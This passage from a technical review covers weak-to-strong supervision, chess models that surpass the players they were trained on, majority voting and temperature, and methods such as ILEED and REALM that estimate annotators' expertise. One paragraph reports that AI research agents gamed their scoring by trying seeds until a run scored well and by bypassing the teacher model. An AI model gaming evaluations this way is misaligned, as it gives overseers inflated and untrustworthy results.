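| Student before fine-tuning | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student, unfiltered labels | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student, trusted labels | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student, correct labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

These figures show that a student can have a high PGR even when fine-tuning barely improves it. The OLMo student has a PGR of 83% with unfiltered labels, but it would have a PGR of 81% without fine-tuning, because it started out far better than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the student's performance before fine-tuning. By that standard, the unfiltered labels gave OLMo only 12% of the possible improvement, and the trusted labels gave it 96%.

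The filter needs correct answers to train on, but they can come from other questions. In this test, they came from a different set of multiple-choice questions. The filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Simpler filters have done less well. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about, which helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time but not when it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

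Any filter that keeps only a weak teacher's correct answers will also tend to keep easy questions. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions improved its average performance but not its performance on the hardest puzzles.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap in another test. A small Qwen model taught a larger one to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had recovered least. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on maths but made performance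 on code worse.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes several of the methods that the agents found. Most of them compare the teacher's labels with some sign of what the student already represents as true. One searches the student's internal states for a pattern that separates true from false, and gives little weight to examples where this pattern and the teacher's label conflict. Another, which reached a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each question and combines its label with the answer the student already favors.

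The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes exploited this by trying different random seeds and keeping whichever scored highest. On the maths task, one agent skipped the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each problem. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but unlimited scoring may still have inflated the best results.

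The researchers tested the method that combines the two judgments by applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by only half a point, which could be chance. The base model's own leanings on those comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers had asked it only to choose A or B in a single token, and they think letting it reason first might have drawn out stronger leanings.

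## Chess models trained only on weak players

The strong students in those experiments started with knowledge that their teachers lacked, but a chess model trained from scratch on weak players' games learns only from their moves, including their blunders. It can still play much better than they do. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three such models, and two of them surpassed every player in their training data. They did so only when the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output, was low.

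### Three models and their ratings

The researchers built three training sets from about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. The sets were limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. A Lichess rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reported that the site's mean rating at the time was 1525 and that only 5% of players were below 1000. Under the closely related Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half.

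Each model is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 50 million parameters. It reads a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learns to predict the next character. It is not given a board, the rules, or any reward for good moves.

Zhang and colleagues rated the models by having each one play 100 games against each of three weakened levels of the chess engine Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. To rate the Stockfish levels themselves, the researchers had them play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, programs that imitate human players. The levels' ratings were about 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points.

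At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although another passage in the paper gives a figure closer to 1450 for the first. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. At a temperature of 1, where a model chooses each move with the probability it assigns to that move, no model surpassed the best players it was trained on.

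A gain of 450 points is far too large to be a measurement error. The exact figure is less certain because the models played only against Stockfish. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that weakened versions of Stockfish don't choose the same moves as weak human players, so the models might score differently against human opponents.

### Why an exact copy cannot win

Suppose that k demonstrators face the same positions equally often, and that demonstrator i plays move y in position x with probability f_i(y|x). An imitator that fits their games perfectly learns the average of their behaviour:

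$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Let R(f) be the average reward for playing according to f, where the reward for a move could be the chance of winning after it. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a learned model f̂ doing better than the best demonstrator:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Their first proposition is that an exact copy never achieves this. Its reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it:

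$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the right move in 60%, 50% and 40% of positions, a model that copies all three exactly finds it in 50%. More games or a larger network would not change this, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The second proposition concerns a model that always plays the most common move, written f̂_max. If f̂_τ is the same model at temperature τ, then

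$$R(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i) \iff \text{for some } \tau \in (0,1),\; R(\hat f_{\tau'}) > \max_i R(f_i) \text{ for all } \tau' \le \tau$$

Always choosing the most common move beats the best demonstrator if and only if sampling at every sufficiently low temperature does too. This proposition does not establish whether the most common move is good.

Choosing the most common move amounts to a plurality vote, in which the winner may have less than half of the votes. If every player has one preferred move, the model's probability for a move is the share of players who prefer it, and the model plays the move with the largest share. A player who varies between moves splits their vote in proportion to how often they play each one. For example, if one player finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder A, and another finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes blunder B,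 each player blunders 60% of the time. Averaged over both players, however, the right move has 40% and each blunder has 30%, so the model plays the right move.

The vote can also combine the skills of specialists. For example, ten players might each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. With 30 legal moves per position, each player picks the right move 13% of the time overall. In any position, the right move gets 13% of the combined vote and every other move gets 3%, so a model that picks the move with the most votes is always right.

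The real models only approximate such a vote. After about 15 moves, nearly every chess position is new, so the model has to infer from similar positions what the players would have done. It also writes each move one character at a time, and near zero temperature it picks the most probable first character, which may not be the first character of the most common move. If 40% of players would move the queen to one square and 60% would move a knight, split evenly between two squares, the model moves a knight, even though the queen move is the most common.

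The researchers used Stockfish to find out where the lower temperature helped. They analysed 100 games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, and compared each move it made at a temperature of 0.001 with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and much of this improvement came from a small share of positions where it made a large difference. The model still chose Stockfish's top move only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. It could improve without finding the best move because weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, and avoiding some of those blunders helps a lot.

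### Six blunders or one

Whether a vote helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Lowering the temperature to τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power. The formula in *Transcendence* differs slightly but has the same limit as the temperature approaches zero.

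Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six different blunders, 10% each. Raising these shares to the fourth power gives 0.0256 for the right move and 0.0001 for each blunder. The right move's new share is 0.0256/(0.0256 + 6 × 0.0001), or about 98%.

In a second position, 40% of players again find the right move, but 45% make the same blunder and 5% choose each of three other moves. The fourth power of 0.45 is 0.0410, which is larger than the 0.0256 for 0.40, so the right move's probability falls to about 38%.

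| Temperature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate blunders: right move (%) | 40 | 73 | 98 | 100 |
| One shared blunder: right move (%) | 40 | 43 | 38 | 0 |
| One shared blunder: that blunder (%) | 45 | 55 | 62 | 100 |

In the second position, a temperature of 0.5 makes the right move slightly more likely, because the three rare mistakes become less common before the shared one dominates. At lower temperatures the model plays the right move less often, and near zero it almost never does. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces errors that players make independently, but makes errors that many of them share more frequent. The same is true of the hundred contractors' answers.

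Temperature doesn't change what the model has learned about the second position. But near zero temperature, the model makes the same wrong move every time, and nothing in its play shows that another move was nearly as probable before the temperature was lowered.

### Do weak players make the same blunders?

Some positions are hard for almost everyone. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) studied endgames with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these completely, so every blunder can be identified with certainty. How often players blundered depended more on the share of legal moves that were blunders than on the players' skill. Amateurs rated 1200 blundered less often than amateurs rated 1800 who faced positions where that share was 0.2 higher. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker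 ones.

Players who blunder in the same position may still choose different blunders. As a rough model of their amateur data, Anderson and colleagues suppose that a player is about 15 times as likely to pick any given safe move as any given blunder. In a position with one safe move and 20 blunders, the safe move gets 15/35 of the vote, or 43%, and each blunder gets about 3%. Most players blunder, but the safe move still gets the most votes. The vote fails only if one particular blunder is unusually tempting.

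Some blunders are common enough among weaker players for a model to learn them. The Maia bots, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's group trained on players in narrow rating bands, always play the move they predict a human is most likely to play. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues show a position with a tempting but wrong pawn move that, according to the bots' predictions, people stop playing only at a rating of around 1500. When people make a terrible blunder, such as leaving their queen open to capture, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time, far better than chance with dozens of legal moves available.

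Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a single network that receives the player's rating along with the position. They collected over a million positions in which the move it rates most likely is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. If Maia-2 predicts the weakest players correctly, a vote among them would choose the blunder in every one of these positions. Lowering the temperature can't correct these blunders, because it favours the most likely move, but retraining on the right moves sometimes can.

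At every rating, simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy. So a low rating did not noticeably reduce what the network represented about the board. The researchers then retrained only its output layer on the best moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised how often the network chose the best move in new positions from 14.4% to 82.8%.

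Maia-2 therefore copies an error even though it has better information. But it learned from strong players' games too, and the researchers chose positions that it could already solve when given a high rating. A model trained only on weak players may have much less knowledge to recover.

### The model that did not surpass its players

Zhang and colleagues attribute their third result to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes additional random mistakes, which a vote removes. In their explanation, the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players isn't just random mistakes, so a vote among 1500-rated players corrects less.

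To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that had occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games from each training set. Their measure was normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here p(y) is the share of players who chose move y and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average H fell as the maximum player rating in the data rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500, as the explanation predicts.

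This is weak support because there are only three data sets, and the common positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame. Entropy also can't distinguish agreement on a good move from agreement on a bad one. In the worked example, the position with the shared blunder has lower entropy than the one with six blunders, but a position in which everyone finds the right move has the lowest entropy. If better players know more standard openings, that would also lower the average entropy.

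The Maia bots are evidence against the explanation. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues trained nine bots on players rated from about 1100 to 1900, and report that each bot plays better than the players it was trained on. They compare playing the bot trained on the lowest-rated players to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Players rated 1500 and above therefore seem to make enough independent errors for a vote among them to produce better play than their own.

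One difference is that Maia's network receives the board position as input, while the *Transcendence* models have to infer it from the text of the game. A rating of about 1500 may be the limit for a network of that size working from text. That would also explain why the first two models reached similar ratings despite being trained on players 300 points apart. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

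### The clean-up effect

Decades earlier, researchers had seen programs outperform the machine operators they were trained to imitate. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a set route 30 times in a flight simulator. A learning program built a separate autopilot from each pilot's records, in the form of decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. The records contained many stray actions, because the pilots were inconsistent or were correcting after a lapse of attention. The researchers pruned the trees until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest version that worked, which flew very smoothly.

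Donald Michie and colleagues had already found this "clean-up effect" in 1990. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) defines it as a clone outperforming the demonstrator it copies, and reports that it had sometimes occurred in every task studied by then, including pole balancing and crane operation.

Each autopilot had only one demonstrator, so the improvement could not have come from a vote between people. But one person's actions at different moments can also outvote each other. *Transcendence* proves this for a demonstrator who acts at random with probability ρ and otherwise chooses the best action:

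$$f_\rho(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho}{|Y|} + (1-\rho)\,f^*(y \mid x)$$

where |Y| is the number of possible actions and f* always chooses the best one. However often this person slips, the best action remains the most common, and a low temperature recovers it. Pruning a tree has a similar effect, since it removes rules that rest on a few odd examples. Neither method would remove a bad habit, such as always turning too late. The clones of the 1990s were also brittle, and could fail completely in situations that the recordings did not cover.

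### Votes on questions of fact

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, applied the same reasoning to language models before the chess experiments. People give varying answers to a question, so a model that consistently gives the typical answer should do better than a typical person. He noted that the model would also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

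Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea with facts about a fictional world. They simulated 100 writers who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had independently chosen false beliefs about the rest. After training on their texts, GPT-2, a small language model, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature, but its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20% at a temperature of 1. The researchers warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a model then needs writers who keep mostly to subjects they know.

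Language models also share misconceptions, which matters when their answers become training data. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. But a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, so the vote did not achieve transcendence as *Transcendence* defines it.

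Majority voting can discard a single model's right answers in the same way. Self-consistency, a common technique, draws many answers from one model and keeps the most frequent. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick the wrong one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

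Better models still have this problem to some extent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that models that reason before answering are wrong less often, but their wrong answers are more often the same.

Voting and low temperatures leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so a developer can still draw more answers and discover that a vote was close. Training the model on the outcome of the vote removes that evidence. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses reinforcement learning that rewards an answer if it matches the majority of the model's answers. It proves that the probability of the initially most likely answer approaches 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right. If a shared error began as the most likely answer, with a probability of 45%, the model would then give it every time at any ordinary temperature.

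## Estimating how expert each demonstrator is

An unweighted vote counts every demonstrator equally. If some are much better than others, a vote weighted by expertise should do better, but a developer who buys answers from a crowd rarely knows who is good. Often the developer has only the demonstrations and a record of who supplied each one. That can be enough to estimate expertise, as long as the weak demonstrators don't all make the same mistakes.

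### Grading a crowd without an answer key

The standard method dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene wanted to work out patients' true responses from several imperfect records of their answers. It starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority answer, and repeats two steps:

1. Compare each annotator's answers with the current guess, and estimate how often that person gives each answer when each answer is true. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the resulting table of probabilities the annotator's confusion matrix.
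2. Use these tables to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that reliable annotators count for more.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two others are right 60% of the time. The first answers "yes" and the other two answer "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that "yes" is correct are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would give "no".

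*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification that has proved very useful. The model's key assumption is that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If two annotators share a misconception, the model treats their agreement as evidence that both are reliable.

### Actions as a mixture of skill and chance

Demonstrations are harder to grade than labels because two robot operators seldom face exactly the same situation, and more than one action may be good. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to demonstrations with a method called ILEED, which learns a policy and the demonstrators' expertise together, without rewards or quality ratings.

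ILEED treats each demonstrator as a blend of the best policy and random behaviour. The probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

where π* is the best policy, |A| is the number of possible actions, and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation. At ρ = 1 the demonstrator follows the best policy exactly, and at ρ = 0 every action is equally likely. For robot arms, whose movements vary continuously, ILEED instead widens the spread of the best policy's actions as expertise falls.

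Expertise can depend on the situation:

$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(\langle f(s), \omega_i\rangle\big)$$

f(s) is a list of numbers for the skills a situation requires, and ω_i is a matching list for the demonstrator's abilities. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, then the function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the policy, the skills and the abilities together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every expertise is fixed at 1, the method is ordinary behaviour cloning.

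In an example from Beliaev and colleagues, the best policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. One demonstrator follows this policy, and the other chooses with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Behaviour cloning learns their average, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. ILEED can recover the best policy by giving the weaker demonstrator an expertise of about 0.14 in this example.

The recovery is not guaranteed. Suppose a demonstrator with four possible actions takes one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The demonstrator could be an expert following a best policy that varies its actions, or someone with an expertise of 0.6 following a policy that always takes that action, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4/4 is also 0.7. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but the learned policy gives that action a probability of 0.7 under the first and 1 under the second. Plain cloning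 would reproduce the 0.7. A method that attributes disagreement to incompetence can therefore end up more confident than the demonstrations justify.

Beliaev and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears under certain conditions, because a demonstrator's expertise can't vary freely between situations that draw on the same skills. But the proof assumes that the skills each situation requires are already known, and in practice ILEED has to learn them.

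### One competent demonstrator in ten

The researchers first tested ILEED in small grid worlds. The player has to reach a goal without hitting anything in Obstacles, pass through a narrow gap in Lava, and fetch a key and open a door in Unlock. The demonstrators were programs. A competent one followed a trained policy 99% of the time, and an incompetent one followed it 1% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The table gives the average reward, which is at most 1.

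| Ten demonstrators | Obstacles, cloning | Obstacles, ILEED | Lava, cloning | Lava, ILEED | Unlock, cloning | Unlock, ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One competent | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Five competent | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| All competent | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Evenly spread from 5% to 95% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

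Sorting good demonstrators from bad can explain only part of the rise from 0.18 to 0.91 on Obstacles, because ILEED still led by 0.31 when all ten demonstrators were competent.

The test also suits the method, because the incompetent demonstrators' behavior exactly matched the assumption in its equation. A vote among demonstrators removes random errors, which may be why plain cloning did just as well as ILEED on Lava.

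ILEED can also settle on a poor solution, so the researchers ran both ILEED and plain cloning 20 times and kept the run of each that fit the demonstrations best. ILEED beat the average demonstrator on Obstacles in 37% of trials with a single run and in 84% with the best-fitting of 20 runs.

### Operators, chess players and specialists

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on Square task demonstrations from real people, the six robomimic operators, and estimated one expertise value for each. Across seven combinations of operators, ILEED's average success rate was 66.4%, compared with a published 61.6% for BC-RNN, the cloning method with memory.

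ILEED gained about seven points on average when both operators came from the same skill group, and about four when two groups were mixed. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. If the gain came from telling good operators from bad, it should have been largest when the operators differed most, so these results suggest that something else in the method helps. This may be the allowance for imprecise movements, which matters most when there are few recordings. But each figure averages only three training runs, with standard deviations of up to seven points, so the pattern could partly be chance.

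Chess provides better evidence that ILEED can rank people. The researchers took endgames with only kings and pawns from Lichess games and sorted the players into five groups by rating. ILEED had no information about which groups were stronger. Its expertise estimates, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. These estimates put the groups in the right order, though the top two are practically tied.

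An expertise of 0.93 means that the players mostly agreed with the policy that ILEED had learned. This policy was poor, so the values are little evidence of how well anyone plays. By Stockfish's evaluation, the policy lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move, compared with 4.00 for plain cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Positions that led to an unavoidable checkmate counted as a loss of 100, which inflates all three figures. ILEED would treat a blunder common to every group as part of the best policy, and would not lower the estimated expertise of players who made it.

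The remaining experiment used specialist demonstrators. A player had to get through Unlock, Lava and an empty room in turn. Each of three demonstrators was expert in one room and followed the right policy only 1% of the time in the others. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, plain cloning 0.10 and ILEED 0.70. ILEED's reward fell to 0.19 when it used a single expertise value per demonstrator, and to 0.10 when the recordings were not labeled by demonstrator.

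When all three demonstrators were expert in every room, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below the best demonstrator's 0.94. The expertise model probably didn't cause this gap, since plain cloning reached only 0.88.

### The same mixture for language models

A method called REALM, from April 2026, applies this equation to supervised fine-tuning. The demonstrators are annotators who pick an answer from a fixed list of K options. If the model gives an annotator's label a probability of P, and the annotator's expertise is b, REALM's loss for that example is

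$$L = -\log\left(bP + \frac{1-b}{K}\right)$$

Differentiating this with respect to the model's internal numbers θ shows how it changes training:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\,\frac{b\,\nabla_\theta P}{bP + (1-b)/K} = -\,w\,\nabla_\theta \log P, \qquad w = \frac{bP}{bP + (1-b)/K}$$

The last step holds because the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same gradient without w, so w is the example's weight. Under the mixture model, w is also the probability that the annotator's label came from knowledge rather than a guess.

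With four options, the weights are:

| Model's probability for the label | Weight if b = 0.9 | Weight if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.004 |

A probability of 0.25 gives no evidence for or against the label, so the weight equals the annotator's expertise. If the model gives the label a lower probability, the weight falls. This helps when the annotator is wrong and the model is right. But when a good annotator corrects a confident mistake by the model, the label gets only about a quarter of the normal weight, even though this is when it would be most useful.

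Training also adjusts b. Lowering the loss raises b when P is above 1/K and lowers it otherwise, so an annotator's estimated expertise rises when they agree with the model more than expected by chance. The model in turn learns mostly from annotators with high estimated expertise. The model and the expertise estimates can therefore make each other more or less accurate, depending on what the model knew at the start and on who agrees with whom.

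An annotator with expertise b is right with probability b + (1 − b)/K, where the second term accounts for lucky guesses. With four options, someone who is right half of the time should have an expertise of 0.33, and REALM estimated that value on one set of science questions.

### Results with real annotators

The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5, a family of small models from Google, on four sets of texts labelled by crowd workers or trained raters. In one version of the experiment, each text came with a single label. In the other, REALM and the methods compared with it had all the labels. The table shows accuracy for the smaller of two models in the version with all the labels. Plain fine-tuning uses every label as it stands, and the last column gives the accuracy after training on correct labels.

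| Texts | Plain (%) | Majority vote (%) | Dawid-Skene (%) | REALM (%) | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| WikiToxicity (toxic comments) | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| SentPolarity (positive or negative) | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 | 70.2 |

On the first three datasets, REALM was the best method in all 12 combinations of data, model size and number of labels, leading the strongest competitor by an average of 2.9 points. The lead averaged 4.2 points when each text had one label and 1.6 when the methods had all the labels. Voting is impossible with one label per text, so plain fine-tuning was the only competitor in that setting, which is also the one most likely to fit a limited budget.

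These pools combined the best annotators with the worst, which made differences in expertise unusually easy for REALM to detect. Half of the WikiAttack workers chose the correct label barely more often than chance. REALM would probably help less with an ordinary crowd, where most annotators have middling skill.

GoEmotions served as a control because its raters were trained and about equally good. All the methods tied there, so estimating expertise did no harm. But correct labels would have raised accuracy by almost nine points, and REALM recovered almost none of that, because knowing who supplied a label doesn't help when all raters make errors equally often.

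### Results with simulated annotators

The researchers also simulated three pools of three annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest pool, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10%. In the easiest, two were right 90% of the time and one 10%. In the third, the annotators were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The researchers tried three kinds of error and three sizes of Flan-T5, the largest with 780 million parameters.

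REALM beat plain fine-tuning in 152 of 162 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points. The researchers tested for statistical significance in the 135 comparisons that involved a single set of questions. REALM was significantly better in 99 of these, significantly worse in four, and not clearly different in 32.

The other 27 comparisons mixed three sets of questions, with annotators who were good at some sets and bad at others. REALM learned a separate expertise value for each annotator on each set, much as ILEED did with the three rooms, and it won every time. When each annotator was reliable on only one set, it led by up to 11.75 points. But these annotators' strengths followed the boundaries between the sets, and REALM cannot represent a person who is good at only some of the questions within one set.

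The researchers report that the advantage grows with model size. In the hardest pool with random errors, it averaged 6.7, 10.5 and 17.3 points for the three models. Most of this growth comes from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. Without PIQA, the averages are 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0. All three models are very small by 2026 standards. A much stronger model may already resist some of the errors without REALM, so these results don't show how much REALM would improve it.

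### When errors follow a pattern

REALM's equation assumes that an incompetent annotator is equally likely to pick any option. The researchers tested two departures from this assumption. In the asymmetric version, more than half of all errors fell on the option listed immediately after the right answer. For the middle-sized model, REALM's average lead in the hardest pool was 10.50 points, almost the same as the 10.52 points with random errors.

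In the systematic version, each annotator always made the same kind of error. The first chose the option one place after the right answer, the second two places after it, and the third three, returning to the top of the list when necessary. REALM's average lead for the middle-sized model fell to 5.1 points. The researchers conclude that such errors partly hide how unreliable an annotator is.

A design flaw probably explains most of the fall. PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, has three options, so moving three places leads back to the right answer. As a result, the annotator who was supposed to be right 10% of the time was always right. The same thing happened to the second annotator on PIQA, which has two options. This made the three pools identical, and plain fine-tuning of the largest model reached 75.60% with each of them. Seven of REALM's ten losses in the study occurred on PubMedQA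 with systematic errors, where about a third of the labels came from the annotator who was unintentionally always right.

The other three sets have four or five options and don't have this problem. On them, the middle-sized model's average lead was 7.1 points with systematic errors and 7.3 with random ones. REALM therefore works well when each annotator makes systematic errors, because the errors differ between annotators and they don't all favor the same wrong answer.

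ILEED did less well with biased demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, distinguished imprecise demonstrators, whose choices vary at random, from inaccurate ones, who consistently misjudge which actions are good. They simulated three demonstrators landing a spacecraft. ILEED's policy earned 1.06 times the best demonstrator's reward when the demonstrators were only imprecise, but about 0.85 times that reward when they were inaccurate.

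Their own method, IRLEED, infers the goal that the demonstrators seem to share and estimates each one's bias as a deviation from it. With inaccurate demonstrators, it earned 1.14 to 1.34 times as much reward as the best demonstrator. But the researchers gave each demonstrator a separate random bias. Because IRLEED penalises large deviations from the common goal, it would most likely treat a bias that all three shared as part of that goal.

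### When the incompetent agree

Each PIQA question has only one wrong answer, so two annotators who are each wrong 90% of the time usually give the same wrong answer. In the hardest pool, 63% of the labels were wrong. Plain fine-tuning reduced the largest model's accuracy to 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. With REALM, the model reached 76.5%, close to the 77.8% it reached with correct labels.

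The mixture model alone can't explain this success, because its loss is lower when the model agrees with the two bad annotators. If the model always gives the right answer, the best fit treats the good annotator as reliable and the other two as guessing, with an average loss of about 0.57 per label. If the model always gives the wrong answer, the best fit reverses these roles, and the loss is only about 0.45.

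Flan-T5's existing knowledge probably kept REALM from failing. The model's initial predictions differed from the bad annotators' labels, so their estimated expertise fell before their labels could change those predictions. Once an annotator's estimated expertise is near zero, their labels have almost no weight, and training does little to move the model toward the solution with the lower loss.

REALM's accuracy depended heavily on how fast it learned the annotators' expertise, as this explanation predicts. On PIQA, the middle-sized model scored 40.9% with a slow setting and 65.7% with one 50 times faster. Accuracy also fell as more bad annotators joined the one good one, from 65.2% with two bad annotators to 54.3% with four and 43.6% with nine, which is worse than guessing. On a set of four-option science questions, where the bad annotators' errors were scattered among the wrong answers,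 REALM still scored 53.2% with nine bad annotators, while plain fine-tuning scored only 20.9%.

The Dawid-Skene method cannot use such knowledge because it takes only the labels as input, not the questions. When all three annotators in the hardest pool labelled every question, a model trained on Dawid-Skene's answers did worse than plain fine-tuning on all five sets. On the science questions, it scored 19.4%, compared with 44.9% for plain fine-tuning and 56.6% for REALM. In the pool with accuracies of 90%, 50% and 10%, it beat REALM on four of the five sets after short training. With longer training, REALM overtook it on three of those four, because the model trained on Dawid-Skene's answers began to memorise their remaining errors.

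A newer method for imitation learning allows for shared mistakes explicitly. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replace ILEED's random behaviour with an unknown bad policy that all the demonstrators have in common. Each demonstrator i produces a mixture of good and bad actions:

$$\rho_i(s,a) = \alpha_i\,\rho^{*}(s,a) + (1-\alpha_i)\,\rho^{\text{sub}}(s,a)$$

In this formula, ρ* and ρ^sub describe how often the good and bad policies lead to each situation-action pair, and α_i is the demonstrator's expertise. Because demonstrators mix good and bad behaviour in different proportions, comparing their records can separate the two.

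The comparison can't show which of the two is good, since swapping the labels "good" and "bad" would fit the records equally well, however many weak demonstrators there are. Pan and colleagues therefore ask an expert to judge at least one action, and one judgement can be enough if there really are only two kinds of behaviour to tell apart. With that judgement and practice in a simulator, their method did about as well as methods trained only on the good actions, even when every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15.

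### Written answers

REALM needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply to most of what contractors write for chatbots. With four options, a guess has a probability of one in four, but a written answer has no comparable figure. Someone who doesn't know who founded a company will write a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it, not random words, so the equation would need a model of plausible wrong answers in place of 1/K. REALM leaves this extension to future work.

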